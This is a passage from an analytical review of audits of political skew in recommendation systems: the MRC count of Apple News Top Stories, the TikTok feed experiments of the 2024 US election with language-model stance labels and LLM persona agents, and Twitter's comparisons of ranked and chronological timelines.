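| Period | Rated stories | Left | Centre | Right |
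|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 620 | 440 (71%) | 180 (29%) | 0 |
| February | 530 | 400 (75%) | 122 (23%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| March | 592 | 434 (73%) | 153 (26%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Full year, reported in November | 6,849 | 4,832 (71%) | 1,936 (28%) | 81 (1.2%) |

Moon's headline figure is the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning stories, which was 60 to 1 for Apple News and 18 to 1 for Google News. The ratio exaggerates the difference between the apps because there were so few right-leaning stories. Left-leaning outlets had 71% of Apple's rated stories and 68% of Google's. If Apple had replaced one left-leaning story with a right-leaning one every other day, its ratio would also have been 18 to 1.

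MRC has asked the FTC for a formal investigation more than once. In March, its president, David Bozell, accused Apple of misleading users about whether they can block outlets and misleading publishers about whether they can apply to join, Fox News reported. MRC sent a second letter on 30 November. In it, MRC questioned whether Apple's practices match its terms and public statements, according to *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (Cornelio, 2026).

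Apple has said little. In February a spokesperson told reporters that the app offers more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Examiner*, and that users can follow or block publications. This doesn't address the count, which covered the stories Apple put at the top. The remark about blocking is also incomplete, because blocking doesn't work in Top Stories or other groups that Apple's editors curate, according to an Apple support page quoted in *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025).

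The legal case looks weak regardless of the count. In *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, Gilman (2026) found no promise of political balance in Apple's terms of service, which leaves little to support the first condition. He also doubts that anyone could establish what users "reasonably expect" of a news app, and notes that the First Amendment protects editorial choices. He thinks a case might be possible if Apple had made specific marketing claims and then departed sharply from them, but Ferguson's letter identifies no such claims.

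### How outlets get their ratings

AllSides rates outlets as left, lean left, centre, lean right or right. It may use several methods for an outlet:

- surveys in which people from across the political spectrum rate articles without knowing the source;
- reviews by a panel with members from the left, centre and right, who discuss the outlet until they agree;
- data from third parties;
- a single reviewer's assessment, which AllSides treats as its least reliable method.

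AllSides intends its ratings to reflect the average judgement of Americans. "Centre" therefore describes how the public sees an outlet, and a rating can change because the public's views have changed. AllSides moved the *Guardian* from lean left to left in 2024, for example. Gilman considers the ratings highly subjective but credits AllSides with explaining its method and publishing the results.

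Another rater, Ad Fontes Media, asks politically mixed panels to score individual articles, then combines those scores into a rating for each outlet. Media Bias/Fact Check uses its own reviewers, who look at an outlet's wording, choice of stories and factual record.

Two of these raters have labelled samples of Apple News articles. Van Zandt (2021, *Apple News*) used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for 100 articles. Weinzierl and Mastrine of AllSides labelled 166 articles from Top Stories and Trending Stories in October 2025, 126 of which came from outlets with a rating.

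| Rater | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| AllSides (rated outlets only) | 66% | 31% | 3% |

The samples come from different years, so this isn't a clean comparison of the ratings. Still, the shares of the app from left-leaning outlets are close, while the shares from right-leaning outlets differ much more. A likely reason is the *Wall Street Journal*, which Media Bias/Fact Check places right of centre and AllSides places in the centre. If MRC had counted the *Journal* as right-leaning in January, its right-leaning share would have been 9% instead of zero.

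Tani (2026), in *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, thinks calling the *Journal* centrist makes little sense, because its opinion pages are plainly right-leaning and Apple features them heavily. The criticism may be fair for the app as a whole, but it doesn't seem to apply to Top Stories. In the first 11 days of the AllSides sample, the editors chose 11 *Journal* stories, all of them news reports on subjects such as grocery prices and empty office buildings.

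### What a story inherits from its outlet

In the same 11 days, 36 of the 65 Top Stories came from left-rated outlets. Judging by the headlines, about a third of those 36 had nothing to do with American politics. They included a CNN report on the Nobel Prize in medicine, a CBS report on a hurricane, and a *Variety* remembrance of Diane Keaton, all of which count as left-leaning.

MRC also counts stories from right-leaning outlets as right-leaning, whatever their subject. Its eight in February included Fox News reports about colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch, and the last one before the long gap was a *Telegraph* report on the civil war in Sudan. Readers can also see a story from a "centre" outlet as partisan. In NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026), MRC lists a *Wall Street Journal* headline about the Republican-led House rebuking Trump among its examples of slanted headlines in the app, although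 its count treats the *Journal* as centrist.

A count of outlets will exaggerate the slant of what people read if Apple's editors pick neutral stories from left-leaning outlets, and understate it if they pick those outlets' most partisan stories. Finding out which happens would require people to rate a sample of the stories without seeing which outlets published them. The audit of Twitter search had a similar problem because it labelled tweets by their authors.

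An outlet can also get its label from its owner. The *New York Times* left Apple News in 2020, but MRC's 620 stories include 30 from The Athletic, a sports site that the *Times* owns. AllSides left The Athletic unrated in its October sample, so MRC presumably gave it the *Times*'s rating. By that rule, the Fox Weather storm report that Apple's editors chose on 13 October would be right-leaning, but AllSides left that unrated too. MRC's total also includes 27 items that Apple made itself, mostly links to its podcast. Even if all 57 Athletic and Apple items had counted as left-leaning, excluding them would lower the left's share only from 71% to 68%.

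None of this explains why right-leaning outlets are missing, and the neutral stories make their absence harder to explain. An editor who wants to avoid partisan writing has a reason to skip some political stories from Fox News, but a hurricane report from Fox News would be as suitable as one from CBS.

### Baselines for the 71%

MRC mostly treats the imbalance itself as proof of bias, which implies that left and right should appear about equally. The table compares MRC's one-year figures for Apple News (71% left, 28% centre, 1% right) with four possible baselines. Each row counts only outlets that AllSides has rated.

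| Baseline | Left | Centre | Right | Apple's skew, left | Apple's skew, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | +37 points | −32 points |
| Titles in Apple News+, 2023 | 54% | 42% | 4% | +16 | −3 |
| Most-visited US news sites, April 2026 | 64% | 21% | 15% | +6 | −14 |
| Google News, same year | 68% | 28% | 4% | +3 | −3 |

The second row comes from *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2023*, by Weinzierl, Ashcraft and colleagues. They looked up the 290 publications in Apple's paid subscription, Apple News+, and found ratings for 48. Of these, 26 were on the left and two were on the right: *National Review* and the South Carolina newspaper *The State*. Many of the others were magazines that publish far less than a daily news site. The list also omits CNN, the *Washington Post* and Fox News, which all had stories in the app. Counting stories would measure supply better, and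 Fox News alone could raise the right's share considerably.

The third row uses MRC's own analysis of the 50 most-visited news sites, 39 of which had a rating. It counts each site once, regardless of traffic. By this measure, the left's share in Apple News is only slightly high. The shortage of right-leaning outlets is more noticeable, with centrist ones taking up much of the space. The six right-leaning sites on the list were Fox News, the *New York Post*, the *Daily Mail*, Breitbart, The Gateway Pundit and Newsmax. According to AppleInsider, a site that covers Apple, Breitbart and The Gateway Pundit don't publish in Apple News. MRC itself argues that aggregators send left-leaning outlets much of their traffic, so part of the left's 64% may result from the behaviour under investigation.

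The Google row shows only that Apple isn't unusual. AllSides' *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026) gives similar results for other aggregators, such as 65% left and 5% right on Yahoo News in 2022. The exception is RealClearPolitics, with 32% left and 35% right. Editors can evidently find enough right-leaning articles to fill a third of an aggregator's page when they want to, but RealClearPolitics specialises in politics and Apple News doesn't.

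Apple News shows more from left-leaning outlets and less from right-leaning ones than expected under each of these baselines. The size of the skew depends so much on the baseline that "71% left" is hard to interpret without one. The near absence of right-leaning outlets is the stronger finding. Chance is very unlikely to explain why none appeared in January, since even if only 1% of suitable stories came from such outlets, 620 random picks would miss all of them about one time in 500.

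### Objections to the method

For its January count, MRC checked the app once a day, at about 10 a.m. until 12 January and at 8:30 after that. AppleInsider objects that this schedule would have missed a Fox News story that Apple featured in the evening, and it found one such story, published at around 5 p.m. It also argues that few right-leaning publishers use the app, and that the editors had featured some of them in Top Stories even during January. In a second reply in December, *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026), AppleInsider blames MRC's own methods for the result.

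The objection about timing is reasonable, because the editors published about 20 Top Stories a day in five slots in 2019, and a single check would have caught roughly a quarter of them. Over a month, though, even a sample that small would normally include some right-leaning stories unless the editors regularly held them until later in the day, and nobody has given a reason why they would. AllSides researchers found no right-leaning outlet among 82 Top Stories, but their count doesn't settle the question because they also checked in the morning, at 10.

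AppleInsider's evening example also dates from after Ferguson's letter, as does a check by Gilman, who found Fox News in Top Stories on 22 March. By then the app had changed. MRC had found no right-leaning stories for 99 days, and the first one appeared a day or two after the letter, on 12 February according to The Washington Times (2026) or 13 February according to MRC. From 13 to 28 February, eight of 320 stories were right-leaning. At that rate, about 50 right-leaning stories would have appeared in the previous 99 days.

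Seven of the eight February stories came from Fox News, which was already in the app when MRC was finding none, so Apple could have picked Fox stories earlier. This weakens the argument about supply, but it doesn't prove that Apple gave in to pressure, and the number fell again in March.

MRC's list of 20 stories may also include personalised ones, a problem that has received less attention. The Top Stories section holds five or six stories, so the rest of the 20 must come from other parts of the page, some of which are personalised. When AllSides staff compared their phones in 2023, Top Stories and Trending Stories matched, but the politics section apparently didn't. MRC's published methods for February and March give the time of day, the number of stories and the source of the ratings, but don't name the sections or describe the account. If the account had a history, MRC researchers who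 opened left-leaning stories to write about them may have caused the app to show more of them. Apple's editors also can't be responsible for stories that an algorithm picked.

The AllSides count avoids this problem and is better evidence, though much smaller. All four of its right-leaning stories (three from Fox News and one from *The Telegraph*) were in Trending Stories. If they had been spread at random among the rated stories in both sections, all four would have been in Trending Stories about 3% of the time. This may mean that readers want some right-leaning news and the editors leave it out, but that depends on who now runs Trending Stories. Bandy and Diakopoulos describe it as algorithmic, but Weinzierl and Mastrine, citing Apple, treat it as the work of editors.

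### What would show suppression

Suppression means Apple passes over stories it would otherwise have used, because of the politics of the story or its outlet. MRC's vice president, Dan Schneider, has called the imbalance intentional. AllSides makes no claim about intent, and its 2023 report lists innocent explanations, such as Apple's partnerships with publishers, the mix of content available online, or one side being better at promoting its work.

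The best evidence would be a record of the pitches Apple's editors receive. A 1% share of the Top Stories for right-leaning outlets would need little explanation if they supplied 2% of the pitches, but a great deal if they supplied 20%. Even then, an auditor would have to compare pitches about the same event that arrived at about the same time. Format matters too, because in 2019 the editors featured only articles in Apple's own format. An outlet that sent its stories as a plain feed could not be featured, whatever its politics.

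Outsiders could try something close to the résumé experiments. News agencies sell the same article to many outlets, and Kawakami and colleagues found 1,509 stories in their Google data with the same title as a story from another source. Suppose a left-rated and a right-rated outlet both carry an Associated Press report, in the right format and within minutes of each other. If the app picks the left-rated outlet's copy nearly every time, differences in content can't be the reason, because the text is identical. The reason still might not be politics, since editors may prefer a publisher for its size or its record of corrections. The auditor would therefore need many pairs of outlets that are alike in those respects. The test would also be hard to run because Apple often features the agency's own version instead.

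Access to the app needs a separate check. If Apple turns away right-leaning publishers, they will be missing from both the supply and the front page, so comparing the two will show no skew. Tani reports that the *Daily Mail* told British regulators in 2025 that Apple had "arbitrarily" kept it out of the UK version several times since 2022, and that Apple then reversed its decision. MRC also complains that Apple wouldn't consider NewsBusters. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and Apple may have rejected many left-leaning sites too. An auditor would need the full list of applications, with the outcome and the reason for each.

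Apple holds nearly all of this information. In a letter dated 19 February, Senator Blackburn's office (2026) asked Cook for internal data on the political spread of featured stories, an account of what editors and algorithms each decide, and the results of any internal audit. Data on featured stories alone would mostly repeat what MRC has already counted. She didn't ask for the stories Apple's editors considered and rejected.

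## TikTok before the 2024 US election: automated accounts and language-model labels

TikTok's For You feed differs from user to user, so auditing it takes many accounts with known histories, whereas one phone is enough to record Apple's Top Stories. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 567 week-long tests of the feed between 30 April and 11 November 2024, and 323 produced enough data to use.

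Each week the researchers set up 21 new accounts, three for each of seven conditions. Six conditions combined a party (Democratic or Republican) with a state (New York, Texas or Georgia), and the seventh was an account in Georgia with no political history. A test had two stages:

1. **Conditioning.** A program played up to 400 videos for a minute each. They were the latest 50 from each of eight channels, picked at random from a list for the account's party. The accounts with no political history skipped this stage.
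2. **Recommendation.** Over six days, the program watched whatever TikTok put in the For You feed, for up to ten seconds per video.

The usable tests produced 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter to keep the comparison fair. They had planned to drop pairs with fewer than 500 videos per account but lowered the minimum to 150 because the accounts played fewer videos than expected. Texas has no data for late July and early August, just after Biden left the race.

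### Same-party and opposing content

A video counts as Republican-aligned if it supports Republicans or attacks Democrats, and as Democratic-aligned in the reverse case. Among the political videos an account received,

score = Republican-aligned share − Democratic-aligned share.

A feed that treated the parties alike might give Republican-seeded accounts a score of +.5 and Democratic-seeded accounts −.5. If the scores were +.6 and −.4, each group would still mostly see its own side, but the feed would lean Republican by +.2, the sum of the two scores.

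TikTok's skew was about that size. Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more same-party content than Democratic-seeded ones (11.8% in the paper's results section), and Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more opposing content. These are evidently percentage points, since together they match the overall skew of about .2 that the paper reports. (The paper defines the skew as the difference between the two groups' scores, but in the example above that would be 1.0, and it would be large for any feed that separates the parties. The sum fits better.)

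Most of the opposing content was hostile.

| Opposing content shown | Democratic-seeded accounts | Republican-seeded accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| Support for the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |

Attacks account for 8.4 points of the nine-point difference between the columns. The difference is nine points rather than 7.5, presumably because the paper calculates these percentages on a different base. Democratic-seeded accounts got opposing videos mostly about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while Republican-seeded accounts got opposing videos about abortion. Both groups' feeds became more partisan as the election approached, although the seed channels hardly changed.

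The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) includes one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on stance labels, which is where TikTok sent the candidates' own videos. About 27% of the showings of Trump's videos went to Democratic-seeded accounts, while 15% of the showings of Harris's videos went to Republican-seeded ones.

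### Labels from transcripts

The other results depend on labels from three language models and cover only the 40,264 videos (22.8%) that had an English transcript. GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 each classified every transcript as political or not. For political videos, they also classified whether the video concerned the election or its main figures, and assigned one of five stances. The researchers used the majority answer as the label. On stance, 89.4% of videos had a majority answer, and the researchers excluded the rest from the stance analysis.

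The average account received about 880 videos. If its videos resembled the whole collection, about 230 had transcripts and about 50 of those were political, so a single account's score is quite noisy. The preprint gives the number of unique videos with each stance.

| Stance | Videos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3,389 | 44% |
| Anti-Democratic | 1,949 | 25% |
| Anti-Republican | 1,177 | 15% |
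| Pro-Democratic | 667 | 9% |
| Pro-Republican | 586 | 8% |

Three political science students checked the labels on 500 random transcripts. According to the preprint, they agreed with each other on stance at an alpha of .886, far above the kappa of .23 for frames in the news search audit. People apparently find it much easier to agree on which party a video attacks than on how it frames an issue. The majority label from the three models matched the students' majority label with an accuracy of .957 and a kappa of .936. The best single model reached only .909, which suggests that the models made partly different mistakes.

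The F1 score was only .784. This is almost certainly a macro-F1, because an F1 pooled over all the videos would equal the accuracy. The models must therefore have done badly on at least one of the five categories. For example, four categories averaging .98 and a fifth scoring zero would give .784.

The failing category must also have been very rare in the test. If the five stances had been as common there as in the table, an error rate of 4.3% couldn't have pushed the macro-F1 below about .88, even if every error was a pro-Republican video labelled pro-Democratic. So at least one category probably had only a handful of examples, and the test can't show how well the models recognise it. (No whole number out of 500 rounds to .957, so the stance test probably used fewer transcripts. Seven errors in 164 would fit, and 164 also fits the accuracy of each single model.)

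### What errors could produce the skew

A weak score on a rare category may not affect the main result much. If that category was one of the two supportive stances, it contributed little to the skew, which comes mostly from attacks. Mislabelling a pro-Democratic video as anti-Republican also makes no difference, because both labels count as Democratic-aligned.

Other mistakes can create a false gap between the two groups of accounts even if the error rates are the same in both, which makes them more dangerous here than in an audit that compares one category across two feeds. Suppose the models mistake neutral reports about Biden's age for attacks on Democrats. Those reports would count as extra same-party content in Republican-seeded accounts and extra opposing content in Democratic-seeded accounts, which is the pattern the audit found.

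The table shows how much skew each kind of mistake would create if it accounted for the entire 4.3% error rate and were equally common in both groups.

| Kind of mistake | Change in each group's score | Change in the skew |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Republican labelled pro-Democratic | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral labelled anti-Democratic | +4.3 points | +8.6 points |
| Anti-Republican labelled anti-Democratic | +8.6 points | +17.2 points |

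The reported skew is about 19 points. Even the last row, which assumes that every mistake confuses the two parties in the same direction, falls slightly short of that. Labelling errors could therefore have inflated the skew or hidden part of it, but they probably didn't create all of it unless they were much more common in the full data than in the test. With human labels for a random sample from each group of accounts, the corrections described earlier for classifier errors would show how much they changed the skew.

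I'm more worried about what "anti-Democratic" means. Under the prompt's definition, a video from the left that attacks Biden for supporting Israel is anti-Democratic, so it counts as Republican-aligned. According to the preprint, 57% of the partisan videos about Gaza that Democratic-seeded accounts saw were on the opposing side. Some of those were surely Republican attacks, but others may have come from the left. TikTok would have had good reason to show those to an account that watches progressives. The accuracy test can't detect this problem because the students used the same categories as the models. Still, the collection has only 239 anti-Democratic videos about Israel and Gaza. If TikTok showed them about as often as other videos, treating all of them as neutral would cut the skew by roughly six points.

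Transcripts also leave out pictures, on-screen text and tone of voice. A creator who rolls her eyes through a clip of a Trump speech may look like a Trump supporter in the transcript, and the students who checked the labels would have made the same mistake because they read transcripts too. In response to this concern, the researchers had students watch 2,000 videos without transcripts from each party's accounts. Far fewer of these were political, but the political ones had a similar mix of stances. This is reassuring about the missing 77%, although a comparison of so few political videos could miss a moderate difference. The check doesn't test whether the models misread the videos that had transcripts.

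### Popularity as a baseline

If Republican-aligned videos are simply more popular, a feed that ranks by popularity will show more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 48 simulated baselines (their methods section says 39). For each week, they

1. took the videos that the accounts had seen up to then;
2. weighted each video by a measure such as likes, plays, comments per recommendation or the channel's followers, in some versions favouring recent videos;
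3. drew as many videos as an account had watched that week, and calculated the score of the draw;
4. repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results.

The observed skew was well above all the baselines, many of which leaned Democratic. This is good evidence that the feed does not rank by public popularity alone.

The simulations don't rule out an effect of supply, because they draw only from videos that TikTok had already recommended to the accounts. According to the preprint, this pool has 2,535 Republican-aligned videos and 1,844 Democratic-aligned ones. An auditor can't tell from the pool whether TikTok favored Republican-aligned videos or creators posted more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate algorithmic rules from content supply. A supply baseline would need a random sample of the political videos posted on TikTok each week.

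The simulations also treat all users alike, whereas TikTok personalises its recommendations. Democrats might watch a lot of Republican content, perhaps because it annoys them, and TikTok might then show more of it to anyone who looks like a Democrat. The researchers looked for signs of this in the comments. Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of those on Democratic-aligned videos, and Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of those on Republican-aligned videos. The difference wasn't significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one this explanation predicts. But most viewers never comment, and TikTok can also measure how long they watch.

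To judge how strong such a hidden signal would have to be, the researchers used a combined measure of comments, likes, plays and shares, which favoured Republican-aligned videos more than any single measure did. To explain the whole skew, the gap between the parties on a hidden signal would have to be 9.4 times the gap on this combined measure. The measured gap in the preprint is only .021 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the hidden signal would need a gap of about .20. Likes and plays cluster near zero on such a scale because a few viral videos set the maximum. The fraction of viewers who finish a video needn't cluster that way, and a gap of 60% against 40% would be large but not absurd. Under other assumptions about how the signal is distributed, the required gap is 29 to 34 times the measured one, which is much harder to believe.

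Other research gives some reason to think engagement matters. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, attacks also had more views and likes than supportive videos, but engagement per view was about the same for both. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim, 2026) examined an apparent shadow ban, in which a platform quietly limits who sees certain posts, and found that a more engaged audience explained the pattern better than suppression did.

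### Seed channels and new accounts

The two groups of accounts may have differed in more than party. Eight of the 12 Democratic seed channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. The researchers matched channels by followers and likes, which paired Jeff Jackson, a Democratic congressman, with the commentator Ben Shapiro. TikTok's algorithm may therefore have treated one group as viewers who liked politicians' speeches and the other as viewers who liked conservative influencers. The first group might then have received general political news with attacks from both sides, and the second more influencers who agree with each other.

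Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they also compared the two sets of seed videos. The sets had similar shares of election videos and of friendly and hostile comments, and their transcripts were about equally far from neutral ones. The Republican set contained somewhat more attacks, but the share of attacks an account watched during conditioning didn't predict how many TikTok recommended later. These checks make a crude imbalance unlikely, but finding out how TikTok classifies someone who watches a congressman would require seeding both groups with the same kind of channel.

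All the accounts were also new, had a stated age between 22 and 24, and were used for only a week. The results show how TikTok treats a young adult who has just joined and sits through everything it recommends. The researchers accept this limitation so that they can repeat the test for six months. Whether the skew grows or fades after a year of real use is unknown.

In a survey of 1,008 TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report a shift towards their own party's content. This seems to support the audit, but the survey covered changes over the 12 months from March 2024, which included Trump's victory and return to office. Those events gave Republicans reasons to find their feeds more cheerful and more pro-Trump, whatever the algorithm did.

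*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites the same team's 2023 audit of YouTube, which found a left-leaning skew in US recommendations. This makes it harder to argue that the team's methods always produce a Republican skew, though the two audits covered different platforms and periods.

### Later audits of TikTok

In April 2025, five months after the election, Yan and Wu (2026) trained TikTok accounts on channels matched by type, such as Kamala Harris with Donald Trump and CNN with Fox News, for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*. The accounts searched for each channel and then watched its videos, because watching alone hadn't produced clearly partisan feeds in a pilot study. Yan and Wu kept the 17 of 20 accounts whose feeds had become political enough and leaned the intended way. People labelled the recommended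 videos, with a kappa of .91 for agreement on a shared sample.

| Videos recommended | Own side | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Nine left-leaning accounts | 45% | 5% |
| Eight right-leaning accounts | 41% | 6% |

These feeds show no Republican skew. With about 60 videos per account, the four-point difference on the first measure could easily be due to chance. The result fits the suspicion that unequal seed channels caused some of the skew in 2024, but TikTok's algorithm or the supply of videos may have changed since the election. Yan and Wu collected these labels only to check their accounts, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 design with matched seeds during a campaign.

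Yan and Wu mainly wanted to know whether TikTok personalises comments. They had the accounts open 65 election videos from centrist channels and compared the top ten comments each account saw. The comments were nearly the same for every account, with an average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) below .08. But on roughly a quarter of the videos, their order differed clearly more between groups of accounts than within them.

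Whether the reordering favours a user's own side is less clear. Of the 14 videos with the strongest effect, only five had enough comments from both sides to test this, and all five came from C-SPAN. On some, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top, while left-leaning comments showed no consistent pattern. Yan and Wu tested ten positions on each video for both kinds of comment, a total of 100 tests, of which about five would look significant by chance. They rightly call this part exploratory.

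*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) followed 68 accounts with interests in US politics, vaccines, climate change or a flat earth. Half of the accounts began with only one of these topics but also liked any cooking videos that appeared. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic received 5,117 videos about US politics, 735 about a flat earth, 126 about vaccines and six about climate change. Cooking videos took over the feeds for every topic except politics.

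The politics accounts that liked only one side's videos were mostly shown videos from that side, and the researchers found no significant difference between left and right. In January 2026, four more accounts liked political videos from both sides. Their feeds leaned strongly left, with a balance of about −.7 at the start and −.8 at the end, or roughly 85% to 90% left-leaning videos. The researchers suggest that current events in the US may explain this. The accounts' own likes may also have added to the lean, since liking every political video reinforces whichever side is more common at first. Four accounts over ten days are weak evidence that TikTok's skew has reversed, but the result is a good reason not to assume the 2024 skew is permanent.

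### AI agents instead of scripts

The program that Ibrahim and colleagues used treated every recommended video the same way, which no real viewer does. In the study by Pecher and colleagues, GPT-4.1 classified each video as suitable or unsuitable for the user, based on its description and transcript. If the video was suitable, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account moved on after a second or two. On a hand-labelled test set, the model identified political videos with 96.5% accuracy and their political side with 94%, but the second figure comes from only 50 videos, which the researchers had found by searching for clear examples.

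In the 2024 audit, a wrong label changed the count but not the feed. Here the same model steers the account and counts the results, as in the news recommenders that vary frames, so a wrong label can change both. If the model labels a left-wing parody as right-wing, the supposedly right-wing account likes the parody, TikTok sends more videos like it, and the model counts those as right-wing too.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* ran 1,120 persona-playing agents on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, 80 for each of 14 personas. GPT-4o decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. For each persona, 20 accounts had a profile that matched the persona, and three other groups of 20 had profiles in which only the age, the gender or the location visible to X was changed. Any consistent difference between the groups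 would therefore come from X's response to the profile.

The changes made no reliable difference when averaged over all personas. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they pointed in different directions. X may therefore treat an older progressive and an older conservative differently in ways that cancel out in the average, but with 20 accounts per group, the individual effects are too uncertain to interpret.

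Every agent also browsed both the ranked and chronological feeds. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed and about 18.4% of the ranked one. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of the chronological feed and about 6.1% of the ranked one, a difference within the margin of error. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts the agent doesn't follow, so the comparison reflects both a different pool of posts and a different order.

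The agents' behavior may affect some of these results. For left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while right-leaning personas saw no such increase. X may treat the two groups differently, or GPT-4o, when playing a progressive, may like and follow angrier accounts than real progressives do. Showing the same posts to real people with those politics, and comparing their choices with the agents', would help distinguish these explanations.

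## Twitter and X: comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one

Twitter, and later X, let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. The chronological feed gives auditors a baseline that the TikTok audit lacked, and they can collect both feeds from the same user at the same moment.

A chronological feed isn't a neutral sample. It gives the most space to accounts that post the most, so a ranking that evens this out will appear to demote any newspaper that posts fifty times a day. The ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the two feeds differ in content as well as order. Users may have found many of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, in which case the chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's influence.

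### Twitter's own control group

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological one. This control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), an audit from inside the company, compared the group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline.

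They counted a person as having encountered a tweet if at least half of it was on screen for half a second. For any set of tweets, such as all those by one party's legislators, the amplification ratio on a given day is

amplification = (*R* + 1) / (4*C* + 4) − 1,

where *R* is the number of people in the ranked group who encountered at least one of the tweets, and *C* is the same number for the control group. The 4 adjusts for the sizes of the groups, and the added constants prevent division by zero. Suppose 2,000 people in the control group and 12,000 in the ranked group encounter a party's tweets. The ratio is 12,001/8,004 − 1, or 50%, so people with the ranked timeline were 50% more likely to see something from that party.

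The audit covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Every major party had a positive ratio, probably in part because the ranked timeline keeps people on Twitter longer and adds tweets from outside their network. The differences between parties are therefore more informative. In the US, Japan, the UK, France, Spain and Canada, the ratio was significantly higher for the main right-wing party than for the main left-wing one. In Germany, the difference was not significant.

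The gaps were widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the UK (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). These percentages make the gaps look larger than they are, because 0% means a party's reach was the same in both feeds. In the UK, ranking multiplied the Conservatives' reach by 2.76 and Labour's by 2.12, a relative advantage of 30% for the Conservatives. In Canada, the Conservatives' advantage was 87%.

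When Huszár and colleagues calculated a ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party in the US, the UK or Canada. The right can still have an advantage in the party figures because those count each user only once. Suppose a party has two politicians, each of whom reaches 100 people in a chronological group and 200 in an equally large ranked group. If both politicians reach the same people in each group, the party's reach also doubles. But if they reach the same 100 people in the chronological group and two separate sets of 200 in the ranked one, the party's reach quadruples. The right's advantage may therefore come partly from how Twitter spread a party's tweets across users.

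Party membership is public, so these results don't depend on a classifier. But the ratio doesn't show whether the people who saw a tweet liked it. If Labour supporters often argued with Conservative ministers, a ranking that favors tweets with many replies could raise the Conservatives' ratio by showing their tweets to opponents.

For news outlets, the audit used links in about 100 million tweets, excluding sections such as sport and recipes where possible. Twitter staff worried about relying on a single set of outlet ratings, so the researchers used both AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. By AllSides' ratings, Twitter amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left (12%). By Ad Fontes' ratings, the most left-leaning group had an amplification ratio of 10.5%, clearly lower than the other groups, which differed little from each other. The two raters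 mostly agree about right-wing outlets, but Ad Fontes places many left-leaning ones closer to the centre than AllSides does. The size of the measured skew towards the right therefore depends partly on which ratings are used for left-leaning outlets.

The low ratios for outlets may also reflect a ceiling. If 80% of the control group already sees at least one link to a left-leaning outlet each day, the ratio can hardly exceed 25%, however many more such links the ranked timeline shows.

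The ranking indirectly affected the control group, since its members saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had found and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences too small.

### Eight accounts and their sources

Twitter's audit measured how many people a party or outlet reached, but not what a single timeline looked like. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, examined individual timelines using sock puppet accounts. They used network analysis to pick eight real users who represented different communities, then created eight accounts that followed the same people as those users. For a month in early 2020, they collected each account's ranked and chronological timelines twice a day.

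| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from the ten most common accounts | 45% | 21% |
| Tweets with a link to another site | 51% | under 20% |

The ranked timelines also contained more than twice as many different accounts, but they made it harder to reach a full news article. They had slightly more tweets about politics and fewer about COVID-19 deaths and health information. Ranking may also have slightly increased the difference between the partisan accounts that left-leaning and right-leaning users saw, but a sample of eight accounts is too small to measure this well.

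*Auditing algorithmic bias on twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021) reports a sock puppet audit in which the ranking made users' exposure to their friends' tweets more unequal. Both this result and the finding on diversity can be true, although they seem to conflict. A ranked timeline can show few tweets from most of a user's friends and still contain more accounts in total if it adds enough strangers.

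### Angry tweets and what users wanted

A user may follow a senator but enjoy only the senator's angriest tweets. A ranking that picks those tweets would differ from the chronological feed but match what the user wants. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested for this by asking users about individual tweets.

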